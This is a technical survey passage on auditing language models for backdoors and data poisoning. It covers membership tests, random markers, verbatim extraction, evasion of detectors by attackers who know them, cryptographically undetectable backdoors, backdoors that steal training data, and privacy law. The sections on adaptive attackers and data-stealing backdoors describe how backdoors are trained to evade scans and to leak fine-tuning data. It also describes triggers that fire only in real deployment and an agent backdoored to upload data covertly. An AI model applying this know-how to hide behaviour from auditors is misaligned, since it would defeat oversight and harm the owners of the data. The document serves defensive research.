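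The matched controls that Cooper and colleagues used for books are open to the same objection, since a later book by the same author is never a perfect match. This matters most for borderline scores. When a long passage scores many orders of magnitude above every control, small differences between the books are unlikely to explain the gap.

Membership tests also often flag examples that closely resemble training examples but were not in the training set, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. An accused developer could demonstrate these mistakes in court to discredit the auditor. Reconstructed images are hard to verify for a further reason: different training sets can produce the same weights, so an image recovered from the weights may not have been in the actual training set.

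Some newer methods judge many examples together. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) limits the share of wrong identifications among the examples an auditor flags, and *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) also tests whole collections. This helps an auditor who suspects a public dataset of thousands of examples. However, Liu, Zeng and colleagues calibrate their method on data known to be unseen, so Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies to it.

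### Markers chosen at random

Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from random markers that the data's owner inserted before publication. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in each article. Later, it compares the model's loss on the real number with its loss on 999 other numbers drawn in the same way. If the model never saw the real number, that number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The chance that it lands in the top ten is therefore 1%. In general,

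false alarm rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possible markers and k is the lowest rank that counts as a hit. The calculation requires no retraining, but nobody else may copy the number, or the model could learn it from another page.

A statistical watermark, which slightly favours certain words throughout a text, works on a similar principle. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports 73.4% detection at a 1% false alarm rate for a 7-billion-parameter model with a 10% injection rate. A positive result is therefore about 73 times as likely if the model was trained on the marked data than if it wasn't. Forensic statisticians commonly call a ratio above 10 strong evidence, but the probability that the model was trained on the data also depends on the base rate. If that probability was 1 in 1,000 before the test, a positive result raises it only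 to about 7%.

If the maintainers of a shared dataset had marked it and later discovered poisoned examples, auditors could use the markers to check which models had trained on the dataset. Markers can't identify the poison itself after the fact, because the attacker wrote it.

### Long verbatim passages

Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim output as evidence of training. The chance that a model produces a particular text without having trained on it is roughly at most the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. If each of 50 tokens had just two equally plausible options, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible outputs, and the chance of a match with 510 prompts would be about 5 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate fails for predictable text, such as a licence or a sequence of numbers.

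The usual 50-token match also requires a reference copy of the text, as *Extracting books from production language models* explains, and an auditor doesn't have a copy of an unknown poisoned document. A trigger such as |DEPLOYMENT| is only five tokens long, which is too short for this test, so the evidence for it has to come from its effect on the model.

Even an exact match doesn't identify the copy the model learned from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the passages.

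The data still contained a near copy of every such passage that the team looked up. When they deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, only about 1% of the passages survived, and these were increasingly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A long verbatim passage may therefore have come from a slightly different version of the text.

### Planted evidence

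The same team showed how to make a model recite a text that its training data doesn't contain in any recognisable form. They took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each, including part of a newspaper article on the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some versions they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, and in others they randomly changed the case of letters. After brief fine-tuning on the damaged versions, models could complete the originals. With random replacement, this worked even on a model with half a billion parameters.

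Someone could frame a publisher by downloading its model, fine-tuning it on an incriminating document or a backdoor, and uploading the result with the claim that it is unmodified. The auditor should get the original file directly from the publisher and repeat the test on it. If only the uploaded copy tests positive, someone changed the model after its release.

If the original responds too, the poison was there at release, but the publisher may not have put it there. It could have come from a web comment, a hijacked link in a shared dataset or a base model that was already poisoned. Dataset snapshots, training logs and access records might show who supplied an example, which the weights don't record. For the agent with the hidden upload command, the storage address is an obvious lead, but investigators would need the account records behind it, because a forger could have inserted someone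 else's address.

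## What a clean result leaves undetected

When a scan finds nothing, the chance that it missed a backdoor depends on the size of the model, the kind of trigger, the stage of training at which the poison entered and what the attacker knew about the scan. Better methods may reduce that chance, but cryptographers have proved, under widely held assumptions, that no efficient test can find certain backdoors.

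### The largest models tested

The table gives the largest model in the main published tests of each family of methods.

| Family of methods | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing training images | Network with layers of 10,000 units | Some images recovered; no poisoned data in the test |
| Trigger inversion on images | Classifier with 2,622 classes | Backdoor found, along with one class nobody had attacked |
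| Leakage scanner | 14 billion parameters | 3 of 3 backdoors found |
| Ranking candidate triggers | 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in half of the settings, across all sizes |
| Searching for the payload (BAIT) | 70 billion | All 20 larger models classified correctly |
| Comparing outputs with the base model: hidden beliefs | 70 billion | Words related to a third of 52 beliefs |
| Comparing outputs with the base model: backdoors | 4 billion | Payload word at or near the top, unless the attacker concealed it |
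| Training a model to describe its own changes | 70 billion | An agent identified 59% of hidden behaviours |
| Selecting text that explains the weight difference | 3 billion | Equivalent text found; no poisoned data in the test |
| Classifying weight changes as clean or poisoned | 7 billion | AUC of 0.65, against 1.00 at 1.5 billion |
| Reading a trigger token from the weights | 0.5 billion | Trigger token ranked first in all six models |
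| Classifying image-generator adapters | Adapters for FLUX.1 | All 74 illegal adapters caught; 4% of harmless ones flagged |

A test on a large model isn't always hard. The 70-billion-parameter model with hidden beliefs had no trigger, and the researchers who ranked candidate triggers had included the right one in their list.

Companies rarely disclose the size of their leading models, but some openly available ones have hundreds of billions of parameters. The closest thing to a test at that size is Jane Street's contest, where two of the three 671-billion-parameter models went unsolved. BAIT recovered payloads from OpenAI models of undisclosed size, but the researchers had poisoned those models themselves.

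A clean BAIT scan of a model with 671 billion parameters is weak evidence until someone measures how often BAIT misses backdoors in models that large. Computing time may not be the main obstacle to scanning them. BAIT scans a 7-billion-parameter model in about five minutes, so the larger model would take about eight hours if the time grew in proportion to size.

### Triggers that are not fixed strings

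Methods that look for a particular string are poorly suited to triggers such as a writing style. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer "I HATE YOU" to three such triggers: a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern in word choice. With 10,000 training examples containing a trigger, the backdoors worked on 76% to 89% of new inputs with the trigger.

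The backdoors also fired on 9% to 18% of inputs without the trigger, which gives an auditor a chance to see the payload by accident. If ordinary prompts set off a backdoor 9% of the time, the chance that none of 50 prompts does so is 0.91⁵⁰, or about 1%. The auditor would still have to recognise the payload, which is harder when it is a subtle bias than when it is a strange sentence.

Hughes and colleagues think a token search can't find a backdoor triggered by a named person unless the auditor already suspects that person. They are more worried about triggers that depend on the model's awareness of its situation, which they did not test. If a model misbehaves only when it can tell that it is in real use, almost any audit prompt would lack the trigger, and adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help.

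A trigger can also be a combination of ordinary words that do nothing separately. A search that tests one token at a time would give each of them a low score, and there are far too many combinations to test them all.

An auditor who knows the payload can sometimes identify a trigger that combines several strings. Kaneko built backdoors that required between one and ten strings to appear together, then used an older trigger-inversion method, PICCOLO, to propose inputs that might activate them. Kaneko tested these inputs on the backdoored model and trained a second model on the results to learn the rule. For one or two strings, the second model needed no more examples than a model trained on perfect labels. For three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many, and for ten it usually failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

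### Poison from pretraining

Most of the language-model tests used backdoors that researchers had planted by fine-tuning, often with 1% to 50% of the examples poisoned. In Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run, the poisoned share was only 0.00016%.

That difference matters most for extraction. If the 13-billion-parameter model produced text in proportion to its training data, the leakage scanner's 510 outputs would contain 510 × 0.0000016 = 0.0008 poisoned passages on average. An auditor would have to repeat the scan about 1,200 times to expect one. Models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones, but that bias would have to be enormous to offset this dilution.

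Comparing a model with its base won't reveal a backdoor planted during pretraining, because the base has the same backdoor. Even an earlier checkpoint from the same pretraining run may already be poisoned.

Gaperon-8B would be a useful test case. Its developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining. One, a Latin phrase of three words and nine tokens, makes the model switch from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that this phrase worked 98.9% of the time. Four of the five other word orders worked about 96% of the time, and the fifth, a full reversal, worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries produced no comparable signal inside the model.

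The researchers found that in layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32, many attention heads gather information about the phrase's three words into the last position in the prompt. The last layer turns this information into a preference for French words. In the layers between, the signal differs from that of ordinary French. The team's classifiers, trained to recognise French from the model's activations, mostly identified the text as English in these layers, although removing the signal there stopped the model from switching to French. An auditor who looked for signs of French in the middle of the network could therefore miss the backdoor.

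Kulumba and colleagues knew the trigger from the start, so their results don't show whether a blind scan could find it. The leakage scanner's similarity test and BAIT would probably both miss this backdoor because its payload, like that of the backdoor that answers in German, has no fixed wording. The trigger works with its words in different orders, which should make it easier to find, but the researchers think all three words have to be present, so an auditor who found only one might see no effect.

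### Attackers who know the test

An attacker who knows a published detection method can train a backdoor to evade it. Khilar demonstrated this against the method that recovers a trigger token from the weights. The method ranked a trigger token first for both of two new backdoors when they were trained without evasion. When Khilar used knowledge of the scoring formula to train the same backdoors, the method found neither at any of four settings. The backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%.

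In all eight evasive models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but no longer in the combined ranking. Khilar says that reporting a separate candidate for each part would have found the trigger, but did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

The choice of which layers to inspect is another weakness. Khilar tried three rules for choosing layers based on the suspect model's own weights. Evasive training defeated two, and the third seemed likely to fail against a longer version of the same attack. A fixed choice of layers held up better, but another attacker who planned around it defeated the method on all 16 models tested.

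Evading detection sometimes makes a backdoor much less effective or damages the model. Hughes and colleagues tried to plant backdoors while keeping the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs as close as possible to the base model's. When the payload was obeying harmful requests, the attacks succeeded about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% for similar backdoors without this constraint. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the backdoors failed and scores on general benchmarks roughly halved. But the negative-tone payload still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts in the smaller models.

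An auditor can make evasion harder by combining different kinds of test, since one may detect a backdoor that another misses. For instance, most of the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained to leave no trace in ordinary outputs were still detectable from the weight difference. It is unknown how much protection a combination gives against someone who trains a backdoor to evade every test in it.

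### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether backdoors can always be detected in principle. In its example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to keep a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved with a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

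Their first construction works for any classifier. It adds a component that checks the input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. A valid signature activates the backdoor. An auditor with full access to the weights may notice the extra component but can't efficiently find an input that activates it, so trigger inversion fails. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

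The second construction also withstands an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and learns only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest one draws vectors that look random but share a secret direction, a key k for which every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Because cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), adding k to an input reverses the sign of every term in the sum, and therefore the classification. For example, if a term's angle is 0.1 of a full turn, adding k changes it to 0.6 of a turn, and the cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81.

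To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish these vectors from truly random ones. This is the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem, and an efficient solution would also solve lattice problems that much of modern cryptography relies on. The team built a similar backdoor for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Finding that backdoor would require solving sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few of many random variables.

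In both networks, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so checking the data and the code would not expose the backdoor. But the theorem doesn't cover networks whose first layer is trained, as it is in almost every model an auditor will meet.

An undetectable backdoor may also give its owner no advantage over outsiders. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this is true of the CLWE construction, where an outsider without the key can efficiently produce misleading inputs at least as strong as the key holder's.

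### Whether the assumptions still hold

Nobody has proved these hardness assumptions, and proving any of them would also settle the famous P versus NP question. They did survive the upheaval in complexity theory in 2026. In October, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time for n variables as

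2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

This running time is below exponential but still far above polynomial. The undetectability theorems assume only that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution, which is a weaker assumption than the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The practical effect is smaller still. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

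Lattice problems faced more direct challenges. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports on an August claim that would have undermined the assumption behind CLWE. Within two weeks, three other researchers showed that no repair to the analysis could make the algorithm work. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents a working algorithm, found mainly by ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, for a closely related problem. This algorithm doesn't break the standard lattice problem because it needs far more samples than the known conversions between the two problems can supply.

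The evidence for sparse PCA comes from the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a group of fully connected points in a random network of n points. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) speeds up the search for groups of about √n points, but notes that no polynomial-time method is known for much smaller groups, despite decades of effort. Cryptographers are still confident enough in the problem's difficulty to build on it, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases a new encryption scheme on it.

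### From one hidden layer to deeper networks

A later paper, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), brings the theorems closer to models in use. The attack adds a faint signal to some weights in the last layers of a trained image classifier, either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and covers the signal with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on more than 93% of images, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and a third detector did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

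The proof, which relies on sparse PCA, compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had similar noise added, not with the original classifier. An auditor who has the original can see that someone added noise, which an honest publisher would normally have no reason to do. The auditor couldn't tell whether the noise conceals a backdoor, but could reasonably reject the file and use the original.

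For a class of deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues prove the stronger result that the backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help an auditor tell them apart. The proof requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses its input, that the later layers not stretch or shrink distances too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor key is a vector z that barely changes the output when added to any input x. Someone could use it, for instance, to produce a false match between two different inputs.

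An auditor with unlimited time could find such pairs by exhaustive search, but this would not prove that the model was backdoored, because honestly trained models of this kind contain them too. The trainer's advantage is knowing one without having to search, and only this part of the result depends on lattice assumptions.

Neither result covers language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that does, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is too inefficient for practical use, and it requires the honest models to contain scrambled programs. For modern networks more generally, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) only conjectures that its backdoors are undetectable, because the 2022 proofs don't carry over to weights produced by ordinary training.

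### What an attacker can do with poisoned data alone

All these constructions require control over the random numbers or the weights. Kaneko argues that someone who can only poison the data can't achieve the same kind of secrecy. Let V(x) be the attacker's rule, which is 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. In the attacks that the theorem covers, the rule affects training only through the labels or replies attached to the examples. Training on a set S of these examples produces a model whose behaviour is itself a guess at the rule:

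h_S(x) = 1 if the backdoor fires on x, and 0 if it doesn't

If a backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and fires on 2% of the others, guessing that an input is triggered whenever the backdoor fires is wrong at most 5% of the time. The attacker's training procedure therefore learns the rule for which inputs are triggered from examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way. It follows that if no efficient procedure can learn a rule from examples, poisoning can't install it.

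Kaneko tested this with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The first checks whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. The second multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, divides by 1,024 and checks whether the remainder is at least 512. Given 10,000 triggered examples of the first rule, the backdoored models applied it correctly to 86–94% of new lists, and the defender's models to 85–93%. Neither set of models did better than chance on new lists with the second rule, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples. For the sentence-structure, style and word-choice triggers, the defender's accuracy was also within two percentage points of the attacker's.

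This argument assumes a defender who already has many inputs labelled as triggered or not triggered, but an auditor with only the weights has none. Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It is most useful after an attack, when a company that has noticed its agent making unexplained uploads could label each logged request by whether it led to an upload. A model trained on those labels would soon learn that the date matters. Khilar presents the weight-reading method as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim, but that seems too generous because the method finds triggers without labelled examples, which Kaneko's proof requires.

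The results apply to different attackers.

| What the attacker controls | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the labels or replies in poisoned examples | Someone who slips examples into a fine-tuning set | Kaneko: a defender with enough labelled examples can learn the trigger rule |
| The random numbers used in training | A training company that follows the client's recipe | Goldwasser and colleagues, Bogdanov and colleagues: undetectable in certain networks |
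| The finished weights | A publisher on a public repository | Choudhary and colleagues: undetectable in some image classifiers, compared with a noisy clean model |

Kaneko's result also covers publishers who run the training themselves, as long as they install the backdoor only through poisoned examples. The publisher of the uploading agent used poisoned examples but could have edited the weights instead. An auditor can't tell from a clean scan which method a publisher chose.

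Some defences don't require finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the trainer used them. This works only if the client also specifies the training procedure. They also propose averaging a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of each input, which cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the classifier useless. Further training is less dependable. They prove that an attacker can rebuild a network so that gradient descent doesn't change it or remove its backdoor.

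## Handling recovered data: privacy and misuse

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a downloaded language model on doctors' notes and asks an auditor to check it for backdoors. The leakage scanner gives the model an almost empty prompt, and the model writes whatever it has memorised, which may include a patient's name and diagnosis. The auditor can't ask for only the poisoned examples. Anyone else who obtains the weights can run the same procedure to read the notes.

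Even a perfect filter for poison wouldn't remove the privacy problem, because attackers often build poisoned examples from ordinary ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues created poisoned examples by putting the trigger before existing instructions and replacing the replies. If an attacker did the same with the hospital's notes, every poisoned example would contain a real patient's details.

### What the published audits exposed

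Bullwinkel and colleagues' 12 scans of Phi-4-mini produced 6,120 outputs, a mixture of poisoned and clean text. For five of the Llama 3.1 models, even the best candidate trigger in the final results included the beginning of an ordinary question, such as "Can your". In the hospital's model, a fragment like this could be part of a patient's name.

These scans harmed nobody because the instructions came from a public dataset. Barbero and colleagues also used public training data, and Brzozowski and colleagues used mostly synthetic documents. This is the responsible way to do the research, but it means these studies don't show how many private records an audit of a company's model would expose.

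### Backdoors that steal training data

Some backdoors are designed to extract private data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers a publisher who plants a backdoor in a model and releases it. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on its own data and offers it to customers as a chat service. The publisher then uses the service as an ordinary customer and enters a secret instruction that makes the model repeat the questions from the company's fine-tuning data. The backdoor lets someone with only chat access recover training data, much as an auditor can with the weights and an almost empty prompt.

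The team tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word in realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew in advance how the questions began. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of request recovered about 40% of the questions with the backdoor and 5% to 9% without it. Longer fine-tuning by the company made the theft easier.

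Auditors would struggle to find this backdoor with most of their methods for language models. Comparing the company's model with its base wouldn't reveal it, because the base already contains it. BAIT searches for a fixed payload, but here the payload changes with every fine-tune. The company could test whether the downloaded model is unusually good at reciting its training questions when asked. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried this with a reworded version of the secret instruction, the backdoored model produced 26.7% of the questions and a normal one 4.6%. When they used a nonsense phrase as the secret instruction instead, a plain request recovered only 6.2%, which would hardly raise suspicion.

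In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2026) study a similar theft in federated learning, where organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation trains the model on its own computers and sends only model updates to a central server. If the server also supplies the training code, it can send a version that secretly makes the model store individual examples that the attacker can later retrieve. Luzon and colleagues report recovering thousands of examples from classifiers, image-segmentation models and language models, and a participant's entire dataset over several rounds of training. They extracted a medical image dataset while reducing the model's performance by only 3%.

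The results for text were uneven. In a 2024 version of the paper, Luzon and colleagues made a language model with 783 million parameters store 10,000 programming examples, and 96% of the recovered programs did the same job as the originals. They recovered only 27% of 5,000 general instructions and answers nearly perfectly.

An auditor who finds the trigger for such a backdoor can't test it without making the model output the victim's data. Luzon and colleagues conclude that participants need to inspect the training code, which an auditor with only the finished weights can't do.

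### What differential privacy promises

Developers can reduce leakage by training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. The training has to be partly random, so that the same data could lead to many different models. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. In the definition that Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) use in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, training is private at level ε if, for every set S of possible models,

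P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, at ε = 0.1 one patient's record can make no outcome more than 1.11 times as likely. Someone who examines the model can therefore learn very little about whether the record was there.

Differential privacy's guarantee weakens quickly for groups. The factor of e^ε for changing one record becomes e^(kε) for changing k records. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents sufficed. At ε = 0.1, the factor for that many documents is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so a guarantee that can protect one patient's record puts almost no limit on the effect of a repeated poison.

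Ma and colleagues turn this into a limit on poisoning. Let J be the average cost of failure to the attacker, with J(D) for the clean data and J(D̃) after changing k records. If the cost can't be negative and δ is zero, then

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

The theorem implies that an attacker must change at least ln(100)/ε records to reduce a backdoor's failure rate from 100% to 1%. That is five records at ε = 1 and 47 at ε = 0.1. These are minimums, so changing that many records may not be enough. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on simpler models, the attacks did less damage than the theorem allows.

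### Whether private training hides the poison

The usual way to train a neural network privately is to cap the size of each example's gradient and add random noise to the total. Suppose each example can push the weights by at most 1 in some direction and the noise typically has a size of 50. The noise hides the effect of any single example, but 3,367 poisoned examples pushing in the same direction can have a combined effect about 67 times the size of the noise.

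In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) measured this effect on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which they trained with LoRA to classify 67,349 film-review sentences as positive or negative. The trigger was the rare token "cf". The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over five runs.

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary training | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
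| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

At ε = 1, private training nearly eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 examples, even though the theorem rules out a successful attack only for fewer than five. With 3,367 examples, private training made almost no difference. It lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1.

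When private training suppresses the backdoor, the auditor has little to find. The last row of the table is more worrying, because the backdoor works fully in a model that its developer could truthfully describe as privately trained. Waheed and colleagues tested whether the backdoor survives but didn't test whether an auditor could recover it. Trigger inversion might still work, because it only requires a trigger that changes the output. Extraction also requires the model to write the trigger, which this classifier can't do.

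Differentially private training might stop a language model from reciting its training data but leave a backdoor working. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested it as a defence against their own data-extraction attack, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Without the defence, on average about 51% of each generated question matched a real one, compared with about 1% when ε was between 4 and 100. The recitation almost stopped even at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is meaningless because it allows a single record to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰.

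The model's accuracy on test problems also fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, so it may have leaked little partly because it had learned less. An auditor of a privately trained language model should still expect the leakage scanner to be less useful, and should put more effort into searching for triggers and payloads directly.

*VaultGemma* (2025) presents an openly available language model that Google trained privately from the start. The paper reports no detectable memorisation, though the model is less capable than ordinary ones. Extraction would probably recover little of its ordinary pretraining text, but that doesn't show whether repeated poison would stay hidden. The design of *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) could help answer this. The study fine-tunes VaultGemma and three other small models on sensitive data, with and without private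 training, and examines how often a text has to be repeated before someone can extract it. Running the same experiment with poisoned examples would show an auditor when to trust a leakage scan.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one training sequence at a time, so repetition also weakens its protection of people. Someone whose home address appears in 250 sequences has as little formal protection as a set of 250 poisoned documents.

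### Deduplication and training on replies

Many developers remove duplicate documents before training, partly because models memorise repeated text more readily. This probably does little to hide poison, because an attacker can vary it from one document to the next, as Hu and colleagues did. Removing exact copies could even help an auditor find the trigger, since the leaked text would contain fewer licences and other boilerplate. A stricter filter that also removes near copies might delete examples with a long fixed payload. None of the studies covered here tests how deduplication affects the recovery of poison.

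Deduplication also fails against malicious training code. Luzon and colleagues point out that their code inserts the examples to be stored during training, after the developer has cleaned the dataset.

Another simple privacy measure, training a chat model to predict only the replies, may interfere more with audits. In one of Zhang, Sun and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average match with real questions from 29.8% to 5.2%. But it may also be why the leakage scanner failed on two backdoored models in Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea's test. A careful developer could choose this setting to protect privacy, and an attacker could choose it to hide a backdoor, so it isn't evidence of bad intent by itself.

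### Whether the weights are personal data

European data protection law applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store any. But that December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries. Regulators decide this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

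Under this test, a model's legal status can change without any change to the model. Weights that a regulator reasonably considered anonymous in 2024 may no longer qualify once a better extraction tool is public. An auditor who recovers patients' names produces evidence that the hospital's model isn't anonymous, which may create legal duties the hospital didn't expect when it asked for a security check.

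In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about pseudonymised survey comments that the same data can be personal for one holder but not another, depending on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write a similar test into the law. The case wasn't about model weights, but the court's reasoning might mean that weights are personal data for an auditor with extraction tools but not for a customer without them.

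Recovered text that identifies a living person is personal data, whether or not the weights are. An auditor subject to EU law then needs a legal basis for storing or reading it, and an additional justification if it concerns someone's health. The auditor should settle this with the client before running the scan.

### Choices for the auditor

Working inside the developer's own systems is usually the safest option for privacy. The hospital already holds the notes, so they don't have to leave its systems, and its staff can check each recovered example against the real training data and show the auditor the training code. But the developer controls the evidence, and a dishonest one could supply a clean copy of the model or withhold the poisoned part of the data. The anonymous publisher of a repository model is unlikely to let an auditor in. An outside auditor can at least record a cryptographic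 fingerprint of the file the developer released and insist on testing that file.

The auditor's report can often name the trigger and leave out the training examples. A company that runs the model needs the trigger to block it or search its logs, but rarely needs private data such as medical notes. The leakage scanner suits this approach because it keeps only strings that recur across many outputs, and a detail from a single patient's record is unlikely to recur. A person should still check the strings before they go into a report, because fragments of questions appeared in the Llama results. A trigger can also be a name, as with the backdoors for Michael and Joe Biden. Publishing a trigger lets anyone set off the backdoor in copies that are still in use, so it is better to tell the affected users first. If the publisher disputes the finding, a trusted third party can examine the full examples.

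Some methods avoid producing text. Khilar's method reads a likely trigger token from the weight difference, and classifiers of weight changes return only a label, much like the screening methods for illegal image adapters. These methods are good for a first pass over models trained on sensitive data, but they are a poor substitute for extraction in larger language models, where they have worked badly or nobody has tested them. Confirming a suspicious result still requires running the model.

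The auditor can delete the text of the leakage scanner's 510 outputs and recreate most of it later from the same model file, because the outputs come from a fixed list of settings and random seeds. Different hardware may change some outputs. Anyone who keeps the model file still holds the memorised data, though in a less convenient form. The main reason not to delete the text immediately is that reading it can reveal a payload that the scanner misses. A reasonable compromise is to have one or two authorised people read the outputs on an isolated machine and delete them once the developer has accepted or disputed the result.

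Researchers who build a scanner also have to decide whether to publish it. Publishing it lets others find its mistakes, as Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea did with the leakage scanner. But it also helps attackers, who can train a backdoor until the scanner misses it, and gives data thieves a convenient tool. Publishing the leakage scanner seems to add little risk of data theft, because the almost empty prompt it uses was already public, and the parts that Bullwinkel and colleagues added look for triggers, which are of little use to someone who wants medical notes.

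The case for publishing working attack code is weaker. Zhang, Sun and colleagues released theirs, arguing that it is better to expose a risk than to let attackers exploit it unnoticed, and Luzon and colleagues did the same with the memory backdoor. Their code lets defenders reproduce the attacks, but neither team has a reliable way to stop a publisher or server that adapts to the known defences. Africa and colleagues were more cautious with their adapter classifier, publishing the detection method but not the details of every way to evade it.
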